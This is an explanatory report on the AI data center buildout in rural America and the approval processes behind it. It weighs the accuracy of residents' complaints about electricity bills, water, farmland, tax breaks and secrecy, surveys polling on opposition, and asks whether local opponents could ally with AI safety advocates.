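# Local opposition to AI data centers in conservative communities and its value as a base for AI safety politics

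## What is being built in rural America, and who decides?

Between 2024 and 2026, residents of rural counties and small towns across the United States, many of them Republican, organized against large AI data centers that technology companies were building. They objected to electricity prices, water use, lost farmland, tax breaks and secret negotiations. Their opposition has interested people who want limits on AI companies for quite different reasons and who wonder whether the two causes could merge.

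A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Industry analysts reserve the term "hyperscale" for the largest, those with at least 5,000 servers and a power rating above 100 megawatts (MW), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A hundred megawatts is about what 80,000 American households use. Companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI typically build or commission hyperscale sites, which often draw several hundred megawatts.

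Most cloud data centers of the 2010s, which stored files, streamed video and ran websites, were far smaller than those built for AI. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* estimates that a conventional data center draws around 10 to 25 MW. AI data centers draw more partly because of their chips. Ordinary servers run on general-purpose processors rated at 150 to 350 watts each, while AI servers add graphics processors rated at up to 700 watts each, which can run close to their maximum for long periods. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), one Meta site began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta converted it to AI in early 2025, which was to raise its power from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026.

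Amazon runs the largest AI data center that was operating in November 2026, a site of about 1,037 MW in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch, a research group, estimates data center capacity largely from satellite images and permits. Its data center figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other equipment add 20 to 40% at peak.

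AI data centers vary more in acreage than in power. They typically need 500 to 800 acres, according to *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, though Epoch AI calculated that its eight computing buildings will take up a tenth of that. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will occupy about 3,650 acres, which Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, compares to a large city's airport.

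Companies use these sites for training, the long computation that produces an AI model, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. One site can do both. Wiseman's working assumption is that training keeps the servers busy about 80% of the time and inference about 40%. Epoch AI notes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, so they matter to people concerned with frontier models, the most capable of their time.

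### Why rural land

Seets and Radde (2026) mapped more than 3,000 operating data centers and more than 1,500 planned ones for the Pew Research Center in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*. They found that 87% of the operating sites are in urban areas and 67% of the planned sites are in rural ones. Of the planned sites, 39% are in counties that have no data center, and three-quarters are in the South and Midwest. A modest facility and a gigawatt campus each count as one site, and "planned" includes land that developers are only holding for possible use, so some of these projects will never be built. But even if half of the rural projects failed and every urban one went ahead, about half of the new sites would be rural, compared with 13% of the existing ones.

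Electricity is the main reason for the shift. Cloud companies used to stay near cities to limit latency, the delay before a user gets a response. Power availability has replaced latency as the primary factor in choosing a site, according to *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier. High-voltage transmission lines cross a lot of farm country, and *Legal and Property Rights Issues Associated with Data Centers* (McEowen, 2026) lists them among the attractions of agricultural regions, along with water and large tracts of relatively inexpensive land. *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture*, by American Farm Bureau staff Higgins and Nelson, adds that farmland is often already cleared and graded, which shortens construction.

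The low price of the land probably matters less than its size and position. In Mason County, Kentucky, where farmland sells for about $6,000 an acre, an unnamed AI company offered one family $48,000 to $60,000 (Gioino 2026, *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*). At the higher figure, an 800-acre site would cost $48 million. Higgins and Nelson put the construction cost of a typical 250 MW data center at $2.3 billion to $3.8 billion. A developer can therefore pay ten times the farm price with little effect on the total budget, but several hundred adjoining acres beside a transmission line are hard to find near a city at any price.

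Developers also expected a friendly reception. As late as 2024, a data center might have looked like a gift to a county seeking an economic boost, according to the National Association of Counties' *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026). Many rural governments rely on volunteer mayors and part-time officials, who must negotiate with a company's lawyers, engineers and financial analysts. White and colleagues describe the relationship as asymmetric. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers target rural territory to bypass city construction bans* reports that developers seek out land beyond city limits because no city council has a vote there, though many counties have zoning votes of their own.

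### How a project wins approval

A data center needs separate decisions from local governments, state agencies and utilities. Many of their reviews run at the same time, so the order below is typical but can vary.

A project usually begins when a consultant for an unnamed company offers a farmer an option agreement, a contract that gives the developer the exclusive right to buy the land within a set period. The developer then tests the soil, looks into the power supply and seeks government approval, and buys the land only if the project is approved. The Nevada Independent's *No land?* explains that Copia Power proposed a 505-acre, 1,000 MW campus in Lyon County, Nevada, without owning any of the land. The only public record of an option is a short filing that omits the full terms, and neighbors have no say in the landowner's decision to sign. One landowner's refusal doesn't necessarily stop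 a project. After the Kentucky family turned down $26 million, the company assembled its site from other owners' land, and the local planning commission has since approved the rezoning of more than 2,000 acres next to the family's farm.

Early on, the developer also asks local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to discuss the project and sometimes even to reveal that talks are under way. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 Virginia projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The same article reports that in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, state development officials signed NDAs in December 2024 and members of a local development board signed in January 2026. The board approved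 the deal in April, the state announced it in May, and a town hall followed in June.

Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer in Boyce, conceded that the use of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) "just feels sneaky to people". He defended it by saying that the company's shares trade publicly, so an official who knew of an unannounced campus could break insider-trading rules without realizing it. This may well be a real concern, but secrecy is avoidable. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, negotiated a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the contracts online.

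Officials decide whether to sign these agreements. A resident who has heard a rumor can file a public-records request and ask the county's lawyer for an opinion. In Wagoner County, Oklahoma, an assistant district attorney advised that such agreements conflicted with the state's open-records and open-meetings laws, and no county official signed one afterwards, according to the news outlet The Frontier.

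Agricultural zoning generally does not permit a data center, so the developer next needs a rezoning, a local government's decision to change what owners may build on a piece of land. A planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, then the county commissioners or city council vote. In Lyon County, the developer first needed an amendment to the master plan, the county's broad map of future land use. It won the amendment in December 2025 after a six-month delay and heavy opposition. The planning commission voted 4 to 3 in favor of the rezoning in July 2026, and the county commissioners scheduled the deciding vote for August 6. Rezoning alone takes 12 to 24 months in Maryland, according to the Maryland Tech Council's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026).

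McEowen tells landowners that zoning proceedings often give neighbors their most effective chance to influence a project's design, because commissioners can attach conditions on noise, roads or groundwater monitoring. They can also refuse a project. A local government that wants more time can pass a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits or construction.

If the land already has the right zoning, the developer can build "by right", which means staff check the plans against existing rules, usually without a hearing. Many newer ordinances remove this route by requiring a special permit for every data center, according to *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists' guide for local governments. State law also limits what a county can do. In "home rule" states, local governments generally have broad authority over land use, while in "Dillon's Rule" states they have only the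 powers the state grants them. West Virginia has removed all local control over where certified "high impact" data centers can be built, as Wiseman points out.

Developers negotiate taxes separately. A government may offer a tax abatement, which reduces or waives taxes, to attract a project. In Texas, a local taxing body can exempt all or part of a property's increase in value for up to ten years. State legislatures grant sales-tax exemptions, and Kansas passed one in 2025 that lasts 20 years for data centers costing more than $250 million. In return for tax breaks, a local government may ask for a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises money, services or limits on the project. Residents can speak when the local body votes on an abatement, and can lobby legislators over the state exemptions. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters approved a measure that requires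 their consent before the city offers a data center developer any tax incentive.

Data centers have generally bought their power from the local utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026), though some developers now build their own gas plants. The company and the utility negotiate the contract, and a state utility commission may review it because other customers can end up paying for new lines and power plants. Residents have little access to this process. In Utah, the commission reviews certain large contracts in a public docket, but the law requires no public notice or comment period for the individual project, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026). Residents can also learn of a project only after an agreement is signed. Claremore, Oklahoma, signed a utility agreement for a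 data center in May 2025, and residents learned of the project in December.

State agencies issue the environmental permits. Most data centers keep diesel generators for power failures, and these can require an air permit. A developer who wants to pump groundwater or discharge wastewater into a river needs further approvals. The public has formal rights at this stage. In Utah, for example, people have at least 30 days to comment on a draft air permit and 20 days to protest a water-right application. But a project that buys its water from an existing supplier usually needs no water-right review, so residents have no application to protest. Air permits concern emissions, so a resident can use the process to delay a project or get cleaner generators, but the agency does not decide whether the county should have a data center.

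### AI safety and the coalition question

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse, loss of human control over AI systems and extreme concentration of power. People who care about it want limits on AI companies, and so do people fighting a nearby data center, but for different reasons. If the company builds in another state instead, a farmer who objected to the campus next door gets what she wants, but someone who fears the model the company will train there gains nothing. A law requiring safety tests for frontier models would not protect the farmer's well or lower her electricity bill. A coalition depends on whether the two groups can support the same policies anyway, and whether local opposition lasts after a project moves or residents get compensation.

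Some evidence suggests that the groups overlap. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) that the opposition is more than NIMBY ("not in my back yard") sentiment and also reflects fears that AI will take jobs or eliminate humanity. A May 2026 survey by the consulting firm Milltown Partners is weaker evidence for this. Only 8% of the voters who opposed data centers knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, so most of these opponents are probably not reacting to a facility they live beside. Their actual motive remains unclear, and the voters in an online panel are not necessarily the people who attend county hearings.

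### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

- **August 2024:** The Colossus 1 data center starts up in Memphis, Tennessee. The record for the largest AI data center doubles every seven months from then on.
- **2024:** Atlanta and Fairfax County, Virginia, adopt data center ordinances.
- **November 2025:** Data centers become an issue in elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, as Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* records.
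- **Late 2025:** Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signs a community benefits agreement with data center developers.
- **April 2026:** Port Washington, Wisconsin, votes on tax incentives.
- **June 2026:** Monterey Park, California, becomes the first US city to ban data centers by popular vote.
- **July 2026:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, orders the first statewide moratorium on data center permits.
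- **August 2026:** Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, bars the state agencies he oversees from signing NDAs on data center projects.
- **November 2026:** The midterm elections take place.

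## What do residents complain about, and how accurate are the complaints?

Residents complain about electricity bills, water, farmland, tax breaks, secrecy, noise and air pollution. This section covers electricity at the greatest length because a data center can raise the bills of households hundreds of miles away, and official bodies have measured the effect.

### Electricity bills

Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that this share will reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Total US electricity use grew by only 0.5% a year between 2005 and 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026).

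The clearest evidence that this growth raises bills comes from the grid that PJM Interconnection operates for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions for capacity, which is a power plant's commitment to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak for a future year, adds a reserve, and buys enough commitments to cover the total. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every seller the price of the most expensive offer it accepts.

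Under this pricing rule, a small increase in demand can be very costly. Suppose a region needs 100 MW and can buy all of it at $50 per MW, for $5,000. If it then needs 105 MW, and the only remaining plant charges $200 per MW, the region pays that price for all 105 MW. The total rises to $21,000, more than four times the original cost, for 5% more power.

Something similar has happened in PJM. The table shows auction prices alongside the data center demand in PJM's forecasts. The prices come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor that checks PJM's auctions, compiled the demand figures in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

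| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Data center demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | (no figure) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW |

The last three auction prices all hit the cap that PJM and the region's governors had agreed on. Utility Dive reported the monitor's estimate that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the first two of those auctions. Even at the capped price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement in the July 2026 auction, and only 525 MW of the capacity it bought came from new plants and upgrades (PJM, 2026). Lahvis and colleagues found that permitting, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future demand were holding back the construction that high prices should encourage.

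To estimate the data centers' share, the monitor compares each auction with a hypothetical one without data center demand. It attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the July 2026 auction to data centers, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion, or 46%. Households do not pay all of this, because data centers pay the higher price on their own purchases and, as PJM points out, some suppliers own power plants or hold contracts that shield them from the auction price.

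Part of the cost is for data centers that do not exist yet. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, so if it expects a data center that nobody builds, other customers pay for capacity they did not need. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor have asked PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction for this reason. In an August letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's ratepayers, had already pointed to the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals" of data centers. If that climate leads PJM to lower its forecast, people who block a project in one county could slightly reduce bills across the region.

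The monitor calculated that wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the first half of 2026, and would have cost about $11 less without the data centers' effect on capacity prices. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (0.9 MWh) a month would therefore pay about $10 a month more if its supplier passed on the full amount. At an assumed retail price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be about 6% of its $162 monthly bill.

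That $10 is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out any effect data centers have on energy prices or transmission. A slightly later figure, $10.48 per MWh, has the same omission (Utility Dive, 2026). But $10 is much smaller than the recent rise in power costs. Wholesale power cost $38 more per MWh than in the first half of 2025, which would add about $35 a month for the same household. Most of that increase came from energy prices, which peaked in January at an average more than three times the June level. Residents of Ohio or Maryland are right to blame data centers for part of a higher bill, but not for all of it.

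### When a new customer lowers everyone's rates

Bills also include the cost of power lines, substations and, in many states, power plants that the utility owns. State regulators let the utility recover these costs, plus a return on its investment, from all its customers, so households may pay for part of a new line it builds for a data center. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told McCullough (2026, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*) that data centers are causing tens of billions of dollars of this spending and that utilities generally spread it across all customers.

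But the data center also helps pay for the existing grid. Take a utility with $1 billion in annual costs that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. A 250 MW data center running at about 90% of capacity buys roughly 2 billion more. If serving it costs the utility $100 million a year, the average price falls to 9.2 cents, but at $300 million it rises to 10.8 cents. At $200 million the price stays the same, because the data center then costs as much per kilowatt-hour to serve as the existing customers. A utility with spare plants and lines will usually spend less than that, while one that must build everything new may well spend more. Regulators can also protect households by making the data center pay separately for what it needs.

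The national evidence fits this picture. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser 2025), a presentation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, concludes that the effect on prices "could go either way". The states with the largest price increases have often had shrinking demand. *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, uses this pattern to defend the industry. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), from the energy consultancy E3, accepts the pattern but notes that Berkeley Lab found an exception in PJM. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county got its first data center.

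I would not read much into the older state averages, since they come largely from years when many utilities had capacity to spare.

Other causes matter a great deal outside PJM. Between March 2021 and March 2026, residential prices rose 73% in Maine, which has few large data centers, and 74% in Maryland. Repairs after the 2024 winter storms alone cost the average Central Maine Power household about $20 a month, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. That is twice the PJM estimate for data centers. In Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada, which host large data centers, inflation-adjusted prices fell between 2019 and 2025. Google's charitable arm supported the review that reports these declines, but its price figures come from Berkeley Lab and federal data.

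Analysts also disagree about whether to blame the data centers or PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the AI industry. Even if they are right, this does not clear the data centers, because a badly designed auction can make new demand needlessly expensive only if there is new demand. PJM's market monitor proposes changing the rules so that data centers either bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep their pledges to protect other customers under PJM's current rules.

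### The 267% claim

In September 2025 Bloomberg analyzed wholesale electricity prices at thousands of points on the grid. At some points near data centers, the price in April 2025 was as much as 267% higher than in April 2020. This is the most widely repeated number about data centers and electricity, but most people hear an incorrect version of it. Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring* reported it correctly, as a wholesale price.

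Other sources wrongly treated the 267% figure as an increase in what customers pay. By November 2025, AllSides (2025) carried a summary saying that prices had risen 267% "for energy customers who live near newly constructed data centers". ConsumerAffairs' *What impact are data centers having on your electric bill?* quoted the owner of an energy company who applied the number to household bills in Virginia. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, used it in a December 2025 letter to technology companies and again in a June 2026 post, which told people near large data centers that their bills had risen "by as much as 267%". Warren's office defended the post by citing CBS News and Fortune, which had made the same mistake. McCullough, writing for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, traced the number to Bloomberg and rated Warren's statement "Mostly False".

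The error is large. Wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a bill, which is about 30 to 50% of the total. Even if a household's supply cost had risen as much as the price at the worst node, its bill would have risen by 80 to 134%. Households also don't pay the price at the nearest node, because a utility generally charges the same residential rate throughout its territory, whether or not a home is near a data center. Residential prices actually rose 42% nationally over the five years and 94% in Washington, D.C., the highest figure McCullough cites.

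The number is also a poor measure of data centers' effect on wholesale prices. The commentator Andy Masley points out that the node was near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. Masley thinks most complaints about data centers are weak and admits that this conclusion is convenient for him, but closing a power plant would raise prices nearby. The comparison also starts in April 2020, the first full month of pandemic lockdowns, when power was unusually cheap.

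Republicans have made similar claims. James Fishback, who ran for governor of Florida, spoke of bill increases of 30 to 40%. PolitiFact found no report or study that supported this, but it did find a projection that data centers could raise bills by 8% nationally and 25% in places such as Virginia by 2030. AEI objects that 25% is the top of the Virginia range and that the middle estimate is 7%. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found that data centers were then paying the full cost of their service. It also found that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

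### Water

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and the cooling method determines how much water a data center needs. In evaporative cooling, water carries heat away as it evaporates, so the operator must keep buying more. A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid past the chips and then cools it with outside air or refrigeration. It needs little water after the first fill but usually uses more electricity, especially on hot days. Microsoft announced in 2024 that its new designs would use closed loops and save about 33 million gallons of water a year at each data center.

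A community that demands a closed loop may therefore get a data center that uses less water but more electricity. If the electricity comes from a plant with its own evaporative cooling, some of the water use moves to that plant. An earlier Berkeley Lab study, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi and colleagues, estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion.

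Claims that data centers are draining the country's water are wrong. Seventeen billion gallons a year is about 48 million gallons a day, or roughly 0.1% of the approximately 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems withdrew in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. Farmers used three times as much water for irrigation as those systems withdrew. If data centers' direct water use grew as fast as Smith and colleagues expect their electricity use to grow, it would still be under half a percent of public supply in 2030.

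A national average doesn't show whether a data center will strain a town's only reservoir. In The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. A utility also has to size its pumps and pipes for the hottest days, when evaporative cooling needs the most water and residents are watering their gardens. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more. To judge a particular proposal, residents need to know which cooling system the developer will install, how much water it may draw on a peak day, and whether the source has that much to spare.

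Construction can also cause water problems. *Their Water Taps Ran Dry When Meta Built Next Door* (New York Times, 2025) describes a Georgia couple who blamed building work about 1,000 feet away for sediment in their private well. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which concluded that its site was unlikely to be the cause. The case remains unresolved, but it is weak evidence about cooling water either way, because the trouble began before the servers were running.

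### Tax breaks and jobs

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment. JLARC put the cost of this exemption at $928 million in fiscal year 2023, which made it by far the state's largest economic development incentive.

Data centers help county and city budgets much more than the state's. Local governments tax the buildings and the equipment inside them, which is expensive and replaced every few years. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data center markets, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. At the top of that range, a county can pay for schools and hold down taxes on homes. Most of this money is a net gain because data centers add no students to the schools and little traffic to the roads.

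Data centers create few permanent jobs. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center in Virginia employs about 50 people full time, and about half of them work for contractors. Construction employs up to 1,500 people at its peak, usually for a year or two. JLARC credits the industry with 74,000 jobs across the state, but most of these come from construction and the spending it generates, so they last only as long as companies keep building. A rural county with one project will have a brief boom and then a few dozen jobs, many of which may go to people from elsewhere.

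If companies would have built in Virginia without the tax break, the state gave up $928 million for nothing. JLARC estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the investment by companies that received the exemption would otherwise have gone to other states. Critics can reasonably doubt so high a number, particularly now that a shortage of power limits where companies can build. But even on JLARC's favorable assumptions, the state recovered only about 48 cents for each dollar it gave up.

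The complaint is strongest where a local government gives a tax abatement of its own. Property tax is a county's main benefit from a data center. A county that waives most of that tax for ten years, as Texas law allows, loses much of the benefit but still has the noise and traffic.

### Farmland, noise and gas turbines

Data centers pose little threat to the country's farmland or food supply. Pew's map includes roughly 1,000 planned data centers in rural areas. If each took 800 acres of farmland, which is a high estimate, they would use 800,000 acres, or about 0.1 percent of the 880 million acres of farmland in the 2022 Census of Agriculture. The country had lost 20 million acres in the previous five years, mostly for reasons unrelated to data centers.

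Many farmers are arguing about what their community should be, which acreage statistics can't settle. The 2,000 acres that Mason County's planning commission approved for rezoning will probably never grow crops again. Farmers who rent fields can lose them when the owner sells, and high offers can make neighboring land too expensive for anyone who wants to farm it. Transmission lines can affect other landowners too, because utilities can often use eminent domain, the legal power to take land for a public purpose, against owners who refuse to sell. But farmers who want to sell also have property rights, and for some families the offer is their only chance at a comfortable retirement.

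Noise comes from cooling fans, chillers and generators. JLARC found that it is generally not loud enough to damage hearing, but that its constancy bothers some people who live nearby. Many local noise rules use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so a data center can comply while neighbors hear a hum in their bedrooms. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 70 decibels at 100 feet becomes about 40 at 3,200 feet, roughly the distance from the middle of an 800-acre site to its edge. This is a best case, because real sites have hundreds of fans and low frequencies carry further. A developer can avoid most noise complaints by putting the buildings in the center of a large site instead of building up to the fence.

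On-site gas turbines can be a more serious problem. Developers install them when the utility cannot supply enough power in time. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI powered its Colossus data center partly with gas turbines, and in spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 there, none with an air permit. The company said temporary turbines did not need one. The county health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025, about a year after the data center started up. Even Masley, who dismisses many other complaints, calls Memphis one of the biggest real problems at any recent data center.

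A data center that generates all of its own power with turbines buys no capacity in PJM's auction and needs fewer new lines, so it raises bills across the region less, but its neighbors breathe the exhaust. Opponents who demand that a company "bring its own power" should therefore ask how it would generate that power.

### Secrecy

The complaint about secrecy is the easiest to verify, as the NDAs in Virginia and Boyce show. Companies do have reasons for confidentiality, since a landowner who learns that Google is the buyer will ask for more money, and a competitor may bid for the same power supply. These reasons might justify hiding a buyer's name for a few months, but not how much water a project will use.

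Yet officials have hidden that information. The Dalles went to court to keep The Oregonian from obtaining records of Google's water use, and gave up in December 2022 after a 13-month fight. This secrecy makes the other complaints harder to resolve. A data center's water use, noise and pollution depend on its cooling system, layout and power source, so residents who can't see the plans can't tell whether their site is one of the bad ones. It is reasonable for them to assume the worst, and they will rely on alarming numbers from the internet instead.

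### Which complaints hold up

Residents' complaints about secrecy are well founded almost everywhere. Their complaint that data centers bring few permanent jobs in return for large state tax breaks is also well founded. Complaints about higher electricity bills are accurate in the PJM region if residents mean an increase of roughly $10 a month. Outside PJM, the effect on bills depends on the utility's spare capacity and on how regulators divide the costs.

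Water use, noise, turbine exhaust and the local tax deal can be serious problems at one site and minor ones at another. A county can do much to limit them by setting conditions before it approves a project. The loss of farmland affects people around a site, but its effect on the national food supply is negligible.

Three of the residents' claims are mostly wrong: that household bills near data centers have risen by 267%, that people who live closer to one pay a higher rate, and that the industry is using up the nation's water.

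These differences affect how long a grievance is likely to last. If a company moves its project from one Ohio county to another, the first county no longer has the noise or the water demand. But its residents still buy power in the same PJM market, so they still have a reason to care about the data center, whether or not they realize it.

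## Who opposes data centers, and is AI itself one of their reasons?

In August 2025, Heatmap, an energy news outlet, asked American registered voters whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. About 43% were in favor and 42% against. By May 2026, 71% were against, including 55% who were strongly against, as Thubron reported in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. Opposition reached 75% three months later, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Heatmap used the same wording each time. Its latest poll surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message between August 8 and 13, 2026.

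Other pollsters who repeated their questions also found large increases. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, recorded a rise from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026 (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). Emerson College Polling put opposition at 63%, up 21 points (*Opposition to data centers growing*).

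*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026), from the Pew Research Center, compares a January survey with one of 10,548 adults that ended on August 9. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

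Pollsters agree more about the trend in opposition than about its level. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked an almost identical question. Annenberg and Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) asked people about data centers in their area, and Milltown Partners asked about one near their home.

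| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | 34% | 38% |
| Fox News | June 12–15 | 1,002 registered voters | 67% | 32% |
| University of Virginia | June | about 3,200 adults | about 65% | under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |

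Milltown's finding that 34% were opposed is hard to reconcile with the other polls. Heatmap found 71% opposed in the same month, and sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Milltown's respondents divided about evenly among supporters, opponents and the undecided, according to RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026), so many may have taken a middle option that some other polls did not offer. But a quarter of Annenberg's respondents also chose neither side, and 61% were still opposed. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people claim to know a lot about data centers. Opinions based on little knowledge can shift with the way a pollster asks, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

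### Republicans and rural voters

Majorities of both parties oppose local data centers in most of these polls, but Republicans are less likely to oppose them. Annenberg found 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed. Navigator found 63% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans and 56% of independents opposed. The University of Virginia also found majorities opposed in every party, with the smallest among Republicans.

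Democrats oppose data centers more strongly than Republicans do. In Gallup's survey, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. In Heatmap's latest poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 percentage points among Democrats and 43 among Republicans. When a Politico/Public First poll asked about development within 3 miles of people's homes, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were opposed, compared with 33% of Donald Trump's (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*).

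Much of the party gap seems to come from views on the environment. In its January survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 11 points on home energy costs and 5 on local tax revenue.

The typical Republican is less hostile to data centers than the typical Democrat, yet many of the fights are in Republican places. This is most likely because companies want to build there, while opponents who live in places like Manhattan have no local rezoning hearings to attend.

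The evidence on whether rural people are more opposed to data centers than city people is mixed. Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural residents, although opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%). Navigator found that 62% of rural Americans viewed data centers unfavorably, compared with 58% of Americans overall.

Heatmap's latest poll is weak evidence that rural residents oppose data centers more than their politics would predict. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 63 points among rural voters. If 60% of rural voters were Republicans, 15% independents and 25% Democrats, and each group answered as it did nationally, the margin would be about 54 points. The extra nine points might come from living where the projects are, but in a rural subgroup of 400 people, for example, chance alone could shift the margin by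 about seven points.

Two state surveys give opposite results on whether opposition is stronger in rural areas. The University of Michigan's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, a CLOSUP survey of local officials, reports that 62% of township officials and 35% of city officials said most of their residents would "strongly oppose" a large data center in or near the community. Townships cover most of rural Michigan, but they also include suburbs, and officials may judge by the residents who come to meetings. In Virginia, the VCU Wilder School found more support for data center growth in the west of the state (52%) than in Northern Virginia (40%), which has most of the existing ones. Support was still close to half in both parties at the time, so rural Virginians may have changed their minds since.

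Women are more opposed than men in the Gallup, Fox News and Navigator polls. The pattern by age is less clear. Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30 (70%), while Fox News found that fewer than six in ten voters of that age were opposed.

### Do opponents live near a data center?

Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a data center near their home. Milltown concluded that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predict opposition better than proximity does, and that proximity is not the main cause. Axios also reported a Pew finding from April that living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to people's views.

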